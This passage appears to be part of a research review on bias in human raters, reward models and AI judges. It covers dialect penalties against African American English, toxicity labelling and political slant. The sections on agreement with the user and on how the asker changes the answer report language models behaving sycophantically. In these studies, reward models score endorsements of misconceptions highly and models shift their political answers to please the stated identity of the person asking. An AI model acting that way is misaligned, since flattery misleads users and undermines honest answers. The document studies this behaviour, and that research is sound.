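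According to FORRT's database of replications, Barlow and colleagues failed in 2024 to reproduce the result of *Exposing Individuals to Foreign Accent Increases their Trust in What Nonnative Speakers Say*. In their experiment with Polish-accented English, neither the accent nor earlier exposure to it affected how much people believed the speaker. The accent did not impair comprehension either, so Barlow and colleagues point out that the result is compatible with Lev-Ari and Keysar's explanation, which predicts lower belief only when an accent takes effort to understand. But the foreign speaker in *Would you respect a norm if it sounds foreign?* was considerably harder to understand than the native one (d = 0.82) and seemed, if anything, slightly more trustworthy. The effect on belief is therefore much less certain than the effect on status, and any effect that depends on pronunciation would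 not carry over to written text.

### How graders react to dialect in essays

Johnson and VanBrackle tested graders' reactions to dialect in writing. Georgia's public universities required students to pass a one-hour essay test before continuing past a certain point in their studies. Critics had long accused the test of discriminating against Black students. In 1974, 37% of students at the state's three predominantly Black colleges passed, compared with 71.4% across the university system. This gap cannot show how graders respond to dialect, because the students may also have differed in schooling and essay quality.

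Johnson and VanBrackle therefore took three old essays, one that had failed, one that had passed and one that had earned a high pass. They corrected the surface errors and then made three versions of each by inserting eight departures from standard usage:

- AAE features, as in "Being successful start with wanting to be successful" or "hisself" for "himself".
- Errors typical of people learning English as a second language, such as missing articles and wrong prepositions.
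- Errors typical of native writers of Standard American English, such as "distraktions", stray commas and sentences run together.

The test's administrator mixed the nine essays in with real ones. The graders had graduate training in English and received $1.25 per essay. They did not know about the experiment and had an incentive to read carefully, because the system locked out anyone who misjudged too many control essays. All versions of an essay were in the same handwriting. After removing repeated ratings by the same grader, Johnson and VanBrackle had 358 ratings, or about 40 per version.

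They report the results as odds ratios for failing. Five of the ratios in the table come directly from the paper. The other four (the 2.1 and all of the last column) were calculated by dividing one published ratio by another.

| Original grade | AAE features against second-language errors | AAE features against standard errors | Second-language errors against standard errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
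| Fail | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Pass | 7.6 | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| High pass | 4.2 | 9.1 | 2.2 |

Johnson and VanBrackle read an odds ratio of 4.2 as "4.2 times as likely to fail", but the ratio applies to the odds of failing, not the probability. If graders failed 20% of the essays with second-language errors, the odds of failing would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.2 gives odds of 1.05, or a failure rate of 51%, about two and a half times as high. The test's procedure could widen that gap, because each essay went to three graders and needed two passes. If graders decided independently, failure rates of 20% and 51% for a single grader would become about 10% and 52% for the student.

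Essays with AAE features did worse in every comparison, and Johnson and VanBrackle list all the differences except the 2.1 as statistically significant. Even the failing essay, when it had second-language errors, had only 0.3 times the odds of failing that the passing essay had with AAE features. The paper also concludes that graders are lenient towards second-language errors, but this holds only in comparison with AAE features. Second-language errors did better than standard errors in two essays and worse in the third.

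The versions had equal numbers of errors, but the errors may not have been equally serious. In the passing essay, all eight AAE features involved grammar, while the standard errors included two misspellings, two unnecessary commas and a sentence that ended with a preposition. The grading instructions allowed a passing essay "a few serious grammatical errors and several mechanical errors", so a grader who followed them could reasonably fail the AAE version and pass the other. Johnson and VanBrackle acknowledge that severity might explain part of the gap, but they reply that the second-language errors were just as serious. Most of those errors did involve grammar. The failing essay's AAE and standard versions shared two errors, which may be why the gap between them was the smallest.

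Earlier studies conflict on how harshly teachers grade second-language writers. Lindsey and Crusan, in *How Faculty Attitudes and Expectations toward Student Nationality Affect Writing Assessment*, cite studies in which teachers graded these writers more harshly than native speakers who made similar errors. Johnson and VanBrackle cite research on both sides. In a 1997 experiment by Rubin and Williams-James, teachers were more lenient when they believed the writer was Asian than when they believed the writer was northern European. Other graders have explained that native speakers "should know better". By that reasoning, AAE speakers get neither the leniency given to learners nor credit for following the rules of their own dialect.

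Of the experiments on dialect and accent here, this one bears most directly on judged quality, because graders scored texts that made the same argument. They gave only one overall grade, so it is unclear whether AAE features also lowered their opinion of the reasoning. Some penalty was legitimate because the test partly assessed Standard American English. A rater comparing two answers about exercise has no such reason to penalise AAE, unless the instructions ask for standard English.

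### Toxicity labels

Annotators who label posts for toxicity judge whether a text is offensive, not whether it is good. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined widely used collections of labelled tweets and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. Tweets with more AAE features were more likely to be labelled toxic. Models trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE or its writer identified as African American. Part of the problem is that some AAE expressions look like insults to outsiders, such as "I saw his ass yesterday", which can mean "I saw him yesterday".

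The link in the existing labels could also reflect differences in what the tweets said, so the team ran an experiment that kept the tweets the same. They asked crowd workers whether AAE tweets offended them and whether the tweets could offend anyone. Some workers also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and others had to consider the writer's likely race. Both groups were less likely to call the tweets offensive than workers who got neither prompt. This result doesn't show which labels were right. Workers who knew the dialect may have understood the tweets better, or they may have been anxious not to seem prejudiced. If they were anxious, using such information as a remedy might not make the labels more accurate.

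These labels affect training when developers ask raters to prefer harmless answers. The reward model that Revel and colleagues studied, for example, strongly favoured harmless text. A rater who mistakes AAE for hostility could therefore lead a reward model to give AAE text a low score, even if the rater has no complaint about its clarity or accuracy.

Raters' beliefs also affect what they find offensive. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked politically and demographically varied participants to rate anti-Black, AAE and vulgar posts, and measured their attitudes to race and free speech, among other things. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate AAE posts as toxic. A general tendency to take offence easily cannot explain this pattern,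 because it would raise both ratings. Beliefs cannot be assigned at random, so other differences between the raters may contribute. Still, a majority label depends on who the raters are, and hiring more of them from the same pool would make the label more stable but no less dependent on that pool's beliefs.

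## Dialect in reward models and AI judges

The graders in Georgia failed essays with AAE features more often than essays with other errors, and annotators often labelled AAE tweets as toxic. A reward model that learns from such people could learn to give AAE text low scores. It could also be bad at judging AAE because preference datasets contain so little of it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for both problems.

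### Answers turned into AAE by rule

To get the same answers in two dialects, the team started from RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a right and a wrong answer, and used GPT-4o to filter out examples containing computer code. Two existing programs then converted the remaining 1,843 examples into AAE. VALUE applies ten grammar rules, such as dropping "is", and PhonATe applies ten pronunciation rules by changing the spelling. In earlier checks, AAE speakers found each VALUE rule at least 91.4% accurate. AAE-speaking linguistics students gave PhonATe's output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

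All 17 models picked the right answer less often in the AAE version. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. Both answers in each comparison were in AAE, so a uniform penalty on the dialect would not change which one scored higher. The drop means that the models were worse at telling a good answer from a bad one. For the prompt "What my partner iPhone PIN?", one model scored "1234" above a refusal, but it scored the refusal higher in the standard version.

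The translation may have caused some of these mistakes. One right answer became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", which is hard to read in any dialect because "is" is missing and "by" is misspelt. A model scored it below the wrong answer, 22.5.

Mire and colleagues then compared the scores of the standard and AAE versions of the same answer. Every model favoured Standard American English, with a Cohen's d between 0.44 and 1.03. For paired data, d is commonly the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the paper used that definition and the differences follow a bell curve, the standard version scored higher in roughly 67% to 85% of pairs. It is unclear from the paper whether the prompt was also in AAE when the answer was. If it was, the scores are not strictly comparable, because a reward model's scores can shift by an arbitrary constant from one prompt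 to another.

A further test avoids this problem by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the reply. All 17 models scored the standard reply higher than the AAE reply, both after standard prompts (d from 0.39 to 0.96, average 0.62) and after AAE prompts (d from 0.34 to 0.85, average 0.57). If the models had rewarded replies for matching the user's dialect, they would have scored the AAE reply higher after AAE prompts.

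### Text that people wrote

Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of human-written texts. Most pairs consisted of an AAE tweet and a crowd worker's version of it in Standard American English. The rest came from other online sources and transcribed speech. The team left the prompt empty because the texts were not written in response to prompts.

The clear preference for Standard American English disappeared. Six models reliably favoured the standard versions, nine favoured the AAE versions, and two showed no reliable difference. d ranged from 0.65 in favour of AAE to 0.34 in favour of Standard American English. Both extremes came from models trained with direct preference optimization, whose scores come from the policy's own probabilities. The average d among the 12 conventional reward models was close to zero.

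A second analysis used a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles AAE. Mire and colleagues correlated this estimate with the reward scores, but they interpret a negative correlation as favouring AAE in their text and as a bias against AAE in their table caption. The caption must be right, since a negative correlation means that scores fall as texts become more like AAE. On this reading, nine of the 17 models tended to give lower scores to the human-written texts that were more like AAE. The correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.38. They are weaker evidence about dialect than the pairs because they compare texts on different subjects.

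The same classifier's estimates may help explain why the rule-made texts did so much worse. The rules raised the average AAE estimate for the right answers only from 0.06 to 0.10, while in the human-written pairs it was 0.19 for the standard versions and 0.39 for the AAE versions. The human-written pairs therefore differed about five times as much in dialect, yet reward models penalised the rule-made AAE far more consistently.

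Strange spelling is a plausible reason for the penalty. PhonATe turned "euthanize" into "ufenize" and "person" into "pussen", and Reber and colleagues' film reviews showed that typos can lower a text's score by two points. The grammar rules also changed some meanings. "I cannot fulfill that request" became "I cannot fulfill no request", which in AAE means that the speaker cannot fulfill any request. A comparison with equally misspelt Standard American English would have shown how much of the penalty was due to dialect.

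However, the results on human-written texts don't show that the reward models are free of dialect bias. Tweets are unlike the answers that reward models normally score, and nobody knows how an empty prompt affects the result. Mire and colleagues call for prompt-answer pairs written by AAE speakers.

### Dialect in the question

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten other reward models, most of them newer, and found a much weaker and less consistent pattern. The test used 1,200 reasoning problems from ReDial, a collection in which AAE speakers rewrote standard questions. Each pair of questions had the same correct answer, word for word. The measured gap was

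r(standard question, answer) − r(AAE question, answer)

Five models gave reliably higher scores after the standard question, three gave higher scores after the AAE question, and two showed no reliable difference. The direction also varied by task: on average, scores were higher with standard questions for algorithms (+0.43) and with AAE questions for logic (−0.08) and planning (−0.14), while the difference for mathematics was not significant. No task had a Cohen's d above 0.25 in either direction.

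Yang concludes that the models have an incoherent dialect bias. But the two questions are different prompts, so the gap between their scores includes the arbitrary constant for each prompt. These constants would explain why the gap flips between tasks and between closely related models. The gap also wouldn't affect what a policy learns about dialect, because the policy doesn't control the user's question. AAE speakers would be affected if the dialect of the question changed which answer ranked higher, but Yang tested only one answer per question.

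In another experiment, Yang used a fixed prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever "in one word or subword" and scored single tokens as replies. Some tokens occurred only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and others only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Averaged over the ten models, tokens found only in AAE texts scored higher than those found only in standard texts (d = 0.24). Dialect tokens also scored higher for most combinations of model and dialect. One exception was a model that clearly preferred standard tokens to those found only in Indian English (d = 0.57).

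These scores are comparable, but "Lil" and "Calculate" have different meanings, and neither is a sensible reply. The reward models may score playful words higher than the vocabulary of mathematics problems, whatever the dialect. Still, Yang shows that a penalty on whole texts need not come from low scores for individual dialect words.

### What each test can show

The table sets out the differences in design. Positive values of d favour Standard American English.

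| Test | Source of the AAE text | What changed dialect | Prompt fixed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right against wrong answer (Mire and colleagues) | Rules | Prompt and both answers | Yes, within each choice | Accuracy 4 points lower in AAE |
| Two versions of a reply to an AAE prompt (Mire and colleagues) | Rules | Reply | Yes | d from 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Two versions of a human-written text (Mire and colleagues) | People | Whole text | Yes, but empty | d from −0.65 to 0.34 |
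| Two versions of a question (Yang) | AAE speakers | Question | No | d of at most 0.25, with either sign |
| Single tokens (Yang) | Words from dialect texts | Reply, and its meaning | Yes | Average d = −0.24 for AAE |

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Mire and colleagues' strongest results are about AAE in the reply, while Yang's main result is about AAE in the question. A reward model could penalise AAE replies and still give a non-AAE reply the same score whether or not the question was in AAE.

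The comparison of two replies to one prompt deserves the most weight because training a policy involves the same comparison. It shows that many reward models from 2024 would steer a policy away from rule-generated AAE, but not that they would penalise AAE as a speaker would write it. The results on human-written texts suggest that this varies by reward model, and that some models may even favour AAE.

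### Judgments about the writer

An AI judge may also connect a dialect with stereotypes about its speakers. In *Nature* in 2024, Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched-guise technique to look for such associations in language models. Their method, matched-guise probing, gives a model an AAE or a standard text and examines which traits it attributes to the writer. For each trait, the measure is the average of

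log(P(trait | AAE text) / P(trait | standard text))

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after an AAE tweet and 1% after the standard version, the pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. The method is covert because the prompt never mentions race or names a dialect.

The models associated African American English with more negative traits, such as "dirty" and "lazy", whether the two texts had the same meaning or differed in content, as real texts in different dialects often do. The writer's dialect also affected the models' decisions about employability and criminality. Larger models and training with human feedback did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse, even though overt racial bias had decreased. Asking a model directly about a group may therefore reveal little about how it will treat that group's writing.

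*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. The study used the 2,019 pairs of tweets that also make up most of Mire and colleagues' human-written texts. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. When the models rated each tweet separately, they gave the standard versions higher scores on positive traits and lower scores on negative ones. The effect was moderate for articulation (d between 0.59 and 0.69) but below 0.2 for determination.

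The differences generally grew when the models saw both versions side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, d rose by 52% on average. Hofmann and colleagues test one text at a time, so their method may understate the bias of AI judges that compare answers in pairs. The increase was not universal, and several other Llama models showed smaller covert effects side by side than Llama 3.1 8B did.

In another condition, the prompt identified each tweet's dialect. DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model then showed larger differences in side-by-side comparisons, which Kondapally and colleagues present as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' findings on overt bias. But naming a dialect differs from naming a race, and a model trained to avoid generalisations about Black people may still favour a dialect labelled "standard". And when the models rated tweets separately, naming the dialect reduced the bias of Llama 3.1 8B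 and DeepSeek-V3.

The crowd workers who rewrote the tweets may also have made them more formal, so a model that rates the rewritten versions as more sophisticated could be responding to register rather than dialect. The ratings are also of traits, so they don't show whether a judge would score a correct answer lower because it is in AAE.

### Unfamiliar English

AI judges might also mark down AAE because they assign it a low probability. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) discusses research suggesting that AI judges favour text they assign a higher probability. A judge with this preference would penalise any unusual variety, whether or not it had learned a stereotype about the people who use it. The three models' ratings of the tweets partly fit this explanation, because the gaps were largest for traits closely related to wording, such as articulation and incoherence.

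AAE is less predictable for current models. Yang measured how well nine models predicted the AAE and standard versions of the ReDial questions. The difference averaged 0.56 on a logarithmic scale, so a typical token in the AAE version was about 57% as probable as one in the standard version.

Models also answer questions less accurately when they are written in AAE. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reasoning step by step, solved 91.1% of the standard problems and 88.0% of the AAE ones. On average, random typos and changes of capitalisation reduced models' accuracy less than AAE did, even though typos may change a question's meaning and AAE doesn't. This makes it less likely that bad spelling explains all of Mire and colleagues' 4-point drop, but that drop was in ranking two answers, which is a different task from solving a problem.

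Yang considered whether the accuracy gap between dialects comes from the way models split words into tokens, since unusual spellings often break into more pieces. When nine models received the text one character at a time, the gap widened for five and narrowed for four, so the cause seems to lie at least partly in what the models learned.

A judge that misreads a question may also misjudge the answers, and other varieties of English cause similar problems. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) first tested models in Standard American English. On the questions they answered correctly, switching to African American English or Singaporean English reduced accuracy by 5 to 16 percentage points on one test and 7 to 20 on another. These figures overstate the effect of dialect because accuracy on those questions starts at 100% and can only fall, and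 even a harmless rewording would turn some lucky guesses into errors.

The direct evidence on AI judges mostly concerns whole languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* cites several studies from 2025 in which judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. Kondapally and colleagues report that Bui and colleagues found that models associated certain German dialects with more negative traits than Standard German. None of these experiments tested AI graders on English written by second-language learners. Missing articles and wrong prepositions also make a text less predictable, so a judge that favours familiar text would probably mark learners down too, without the relative leniency of the graders in Georgia.

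Dialect can also change the labels that a model assigns to a text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used six open-weight models to classify 17,479 AAE tweets and their standard translations as positive, negative or neutral. Because another model had produced the translations, the researchers also had it translate them back into AAE, and they looked at tweets that kept the same label after this back-translation. For four of the models, the standard version of these tweets received a different label in 13% to 21% of cases. For the other two, the figures were 42% and 48%, but much of this may be random variation, since these models often gave different labels to two AAE versions of the same tweet.

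### Whether a reply should match the user's dialect

When prompts were in AAE, the reward models in Mire and colleagues' study scored replies in standard English higher than replies in AAE. This is a fault only if people who write in AAE want a different kind of reply. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans which dialect they wanted a language model to use in seven situations, including work assistants, customer service, email and text messages. Participants could choose Standard American English, AAE, automatic matching, a setting that let the user decide, or no preference.

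Most participants tended to want either standard English or a choice of dialect. They favoured standard English for email and other formal uses and were more open to AAE in casual ones. They found automatic matching of the user's dialect more acceptable in text messages than elsewhere. A reward model that always favours standard replies would therefore suit many of them in an email but not necessarily in a chat. A rule that every reply must match the user's dialect would also go against what many of them wanted.

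In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) took 100 chatbot dialogues on subjects such as shopping, health care and education, and used three language models to translate the chatbot's turns into light, medium or heavy AAE. Twelve university students who regularly used AAE rated the nine resulting versions and a standard one. The standard chatbot scored best on every characteristic, by especially large margins for trustworthiness and suitability for its role. Ratings tended to get worse as the AAE got heavier.

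These results don't clearly support the reward models' preference, because the experiment did not test mirroring. Finch and colleagues translated only the chatbot's turns, so the AAE chatbot was talking to someone who wrote standard English. The students also judged conversations they had not taken part in. An observer who sees no reason for a reply in AAE may find it odd, though it might seem natural to someone who had just used AAE.

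The quality of the AAE also matters. The heavy versions averaged more than three respellings per turn, and raters said that most of the models sounded like a young man, although the instructions described a middle-aged woman. Finch and colleagues suspect that the respellings made the dialect seem exaggerated and offensive. Mire and colleagues' rule-generated texts have the same weakness, so the students and the reward models may have penalized a caricature of AAE rather than AAE itself.

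In speech, however, eight AAE speakers preferred a chatbot with an African American voice to one with a standard American voice, and they liked it best when it used standard wording. With light AAE, it still scored higher than the standard chatbot on warmth, similarity to the listener and willingness to engage, but with heavy AAE it did not. These listeners evidently valued some signs of a shared background, though 12 students and eight listeners from one university can't represent all AAE speakers.

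Current models can produce more convincing AAE when they have real examples to follow. Sandoval and colleagues gave three models two to five samples and had 228 Black Americans judge the results. On average, raters found most of the output neither mocking nor offensive. But a model that replies in AAE can easily overdo it. On a scale from −2 to 2, raters put the presence of AAE features at 1.18 for GPT-4o mini's continuations of interviews and only 0.18 for the speakers' own words. They also found Llama 3's continuations of tweets slightly mocking (0.14), but not the original tweets (−0.79).

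The case for matching the user's dialect is stronger when a model continues the user's own text, as in autocomplete, because switching to standard English changes how the user sounds to other people. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested this by having models choose between two continuations of an AAE tweet. Phi-4 chose the standard one 59.9% of the time, while Gemma-3 chose the AAE one 63.4% of the time. But on a separate test set, Gemma-3 chose AAE only 42.9% of the time, and all six models leaned towards the standard continuation. When the tweet's opening was in standard English, they chose the matching continuation in 75.5% to 89.1% of cases. Some AAE speakers may welcome the change in a work email, but a model that makes it without being asked takes that decision away from them.

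## Political agreement, political slant and judged quality

A reply can match the user's opinions as well as their dialect. Suppose someone who opposes the death penalty asks whether the United States should abolish it. One answer argues for abolition, and another gives the case on each side. The user may prefer the first answer because they agree with it. They may also notice its slant and think better or worse of it as a result. A reward model may score arguments for abolition higher than arguments against it, even if the model's training data contain nothing about the death penalty.

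Discussions of political bias often merge these three links, but each can exist without the others. Suppose every rater picks the answer from their own side of politics 70% of the time. If half the raters lean left and half lean right, left-leaning answers win 50% of comparisons, and a reward model trained on the pooled votes has no reason to favour either side. If 60% of the raters lean left, left-leaning answers win

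0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

or 54% of the time, a lead of only 0.16 points in a Bradley-Terry model. But when prompts reveal what users think, even a balanced pool of raters can teach a reward model to favour whatever the user already believes. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this pattern in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". A logistic regression predicted people's choices from these comparisons. Its predictions were correct for 71.3% of new pairs, making it nearly as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (about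 72%).

With the other features equal, no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though authoritativeness sometimes predicted choices better. Truthfulness also helped an answer to win. The 65.5% win rate of structured answers suggests a larger effect, but it was not adjusted for other features, and the regression was designed to shrink every estimate towards zero.

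The feature is also much broader than political agreement. Giving vegetarian recipes to someone who says they are vegetarian matches their stated preferences but is not flattery.

Sharma and colleagues also used 266 misconceptions to test whether crowd workers preferred an answer that convincingly endorsed a misconception or one that corrected it and explained why. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They were not the people who held the misconceptions, so the experiment measured how well they detected falsehoods rather than how much they liked agreement.

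The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. Style may account for much of that figure, because another reward model had selected the endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the bare correction gave no details. Against corrections with an explanation, the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions and usually scored lower for the others.

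A regression on agreement doesn't show whether the user was right. To address this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI grader judge both whether each claim in a user's message was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. They applied the grader to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

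| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When two answers differed in agreeableness, people preferred the more agreeable one in 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this preference is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. That describes HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena, where the preference was largest for invalid moral claims. However, the paper reports any category with more than 100 examples, so the figure for a single category may be imprecise.

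Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own messages, which may explain why they reward agreement with claims that the grader considers wrong. In HH-RLHF, raters chose as if they had written the request, so the beliefs in it were not necessarily theirs. None of these figures is specifically about politics, though contested moral claims are probably similar to political ones.

### Partisans as raters

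Raters' beliefs can affect which posts they label toxic, so they could plausibly affect ratings of quality too. The most direct evidence comes from a survey by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, which Hall describes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. Americans judged the slant and quality of answers that models released by late summer 2025 gave to contested political questions. Republicans and Democrats each rated answers slanted towards their own party higher than independents and members of the other party did. But all three groups rated unslanted answers much higher than answers slanted towards either party.

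The raters themselves decided which answers were slanted, so they may have called some answers slanted because they thought they were poor. Unslanted answers may also have covered more arguments, which would make them better for reasons that have little to do with politics.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) avoids the first problem because the researchers set each chatbot's stance. Average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that agreed with the participant and 4.56 for one that disagreed. The difference between the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.8. Stance had weaker and less robust effects on participants' ratings of communication quality. Agreement could also reduce trust. One participant found the opposing chatbot unreliable because it adopted her opinion as soon as she questioned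 it.

People's choice of a source can be partisan even when their response to its content is not. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. One used left-leaning news outlets and was told to convey left-leaning principles, and the other used right-leaning outlets and was told to convey right-leaning principles. When 293 Americans could choose between them, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

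In a separate experiment, 412 people used both chatbots. When a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust in the headline rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale. A chatbot from the participant's own side produced the larger increase in about 55% of comparisons with one from the other side, counting ties as half. The difference was clearer for headlines politically distant from the participant. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by 0.96 points.

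These participants rated headlines, and research on news doesn't clearly show how they would have rated the answers. Zoizner and colleagues (2025) found that people strongly preferred news from like-minded sources and rated news attributed to AI as negatively as news from the other side. In an experiment reported by PsyPost, politically biased wording earned the most trust from a speaker's own side, while neutral wording worked best across party lines.

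None of these experiments had partisans rate the quality of equally accurate AI answers that differed only in political slant, so they provide no reliable estimate of how much political agreement raises a rating.

### Perceived slant

Researchers have much more evidence on whether people see a slant. In an earlier round of their survey, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed Americans pairs of answers to questions on 30 political topics, such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 assessments of 24 models by 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views.

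Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that participants saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. Average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were close enough to neutral that the difference could be chance. In the later round, xAI's Grok seemed the most left-leaning, although its owner, Elon Musk, has promised a politically neutral model. All these models have since had successors, which may differ.

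The team also instructed models to take a neutral stance. The new answers more often contained words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". Participants found them less slanted and of higher quality, and were more willing to trust them and use the models that wrote them. Perceived slant fell particularly sharply among Republicans.

The evidence that raters and reward models penalise hedging need not conflict with this, because it comes mostly from tests that used questions with known answers, such as the capital of Australia. One of Google's models wrote about the death penalty that "There is no widespread consensus on this issue", which is an accurate statement about a dispute over values. The same statement would be a poor answer to a question that the evidence has settled.

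Hall points out that people may see a false answer as neutral and a correct one as slanted, so perceived slant is not the same as error. The survey largely avoided this problem by asking about conflicts of values, so its results may not apply to questions of fact. Hall's example of misguided neutrality is a 2024 Gemini answer that left it to each individual to decide whether Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Hall also warns that neutrality can favour the status quo, which is itself a political position.

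### How the asker changes the answer

A model's apparent politics also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models questions from American opinion surveys and checked whether each model's responses were closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers. They then repeated the 500 questions that divided the parties most, adding a sentence in which the asker claimed a political identity.

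| Stated identity of the asker | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---:|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

All six models moved from the Democratic side of the midpoint to the Republican side when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. In a follow-up, the models had to guess which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the asker gave no identity, 75% of their guesses were the answer Democrats favour. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the models' usual Democratic lean comes from presuming that the asker is a researcher and giving the answers a researcher would want.

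The results rule out a completely fixed lean, but the reason for the shift is less certain. The added sentence was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", which a model could take as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel report that models that started further left moved further right (a correlation of 0.80). But with only six models, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.98, and a model that starts further left has more room to move right.

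Models may not be equally sycophantic towards both political sides. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones in online debates. This is compatible with a model shifting further for conservatives, because it can do so and still adopt more of a progressive's positions. The study also found that adapting models to different political material could change which users they favoured.

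### AI raters and party names

Developers increasingly use AI judges to check for slant, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both graded their models' political answers with models of their own. Hall objects that such grades frequently differ from the public's perceptions. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

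AI raters may also respond to a party's name instead of the text. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated an experiment in which ten people had labelled 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. Some versions of a statement named a party after "We" in sentences such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", and others did not. Vallejo Vera and Driggers showed every version to two GPT models and two Llama models.

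Naming the Greens raised the share of statements that the models labelled positive by 13.9 percentage points, and naming the centre-left Social Democrats raised it by 6.7 points. Naming the far-right Freedom Party lowered it by 15.9 points. Both the models and the human coders responded to the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party, but only the models responded to those of the two centrist parties.

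Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names influence models more than people. In a regression that accounts for differences between statements, naming the Greens increased the chance of a positive label by 46 points for models and 22 for people. However, this type of regression gives larger effects when labels vary less at random, and models run at their most predictable settings probably vary less than people do, so some of the gap may reflect the models' consistency.

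Using the party's name can be reasonable, because "modern and objective" is vague and the Greens and the Freedom Party probably mean different things by it. The task was to identify a position on immigration, not to judge quality. The experiment did not test whether a party's name affects an AI judge when it checks whether a sentence is grammatical or a statistic is correct, where the name would be clearly irrelevant.

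### Reward models that favour one side

The political slant in a model's answers could come partly from its reward model. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. Three open-source reward models, trained on ordinary preference data, all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The slant was stronger in larger models, but the three also differed in their training data and methods.

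Preference data mix many goals, so the team next trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: facts about entities in Wikipedia, school science, questions that invite common misconceptions, and obvious facts generated by language models. They trained models of three sizes on each dataset, and in 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning political statements scored higher on average. This lean usually grew with model size. Since the models of different sizes shared training data, this is better evidence for an effect of size than the comparison of open-source models.

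In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open-source reward models score the possible answers to survey questions, turned the scores into probabilities and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models most closely matched less-educated people from the South, and matched groups with more extreme political views less well.

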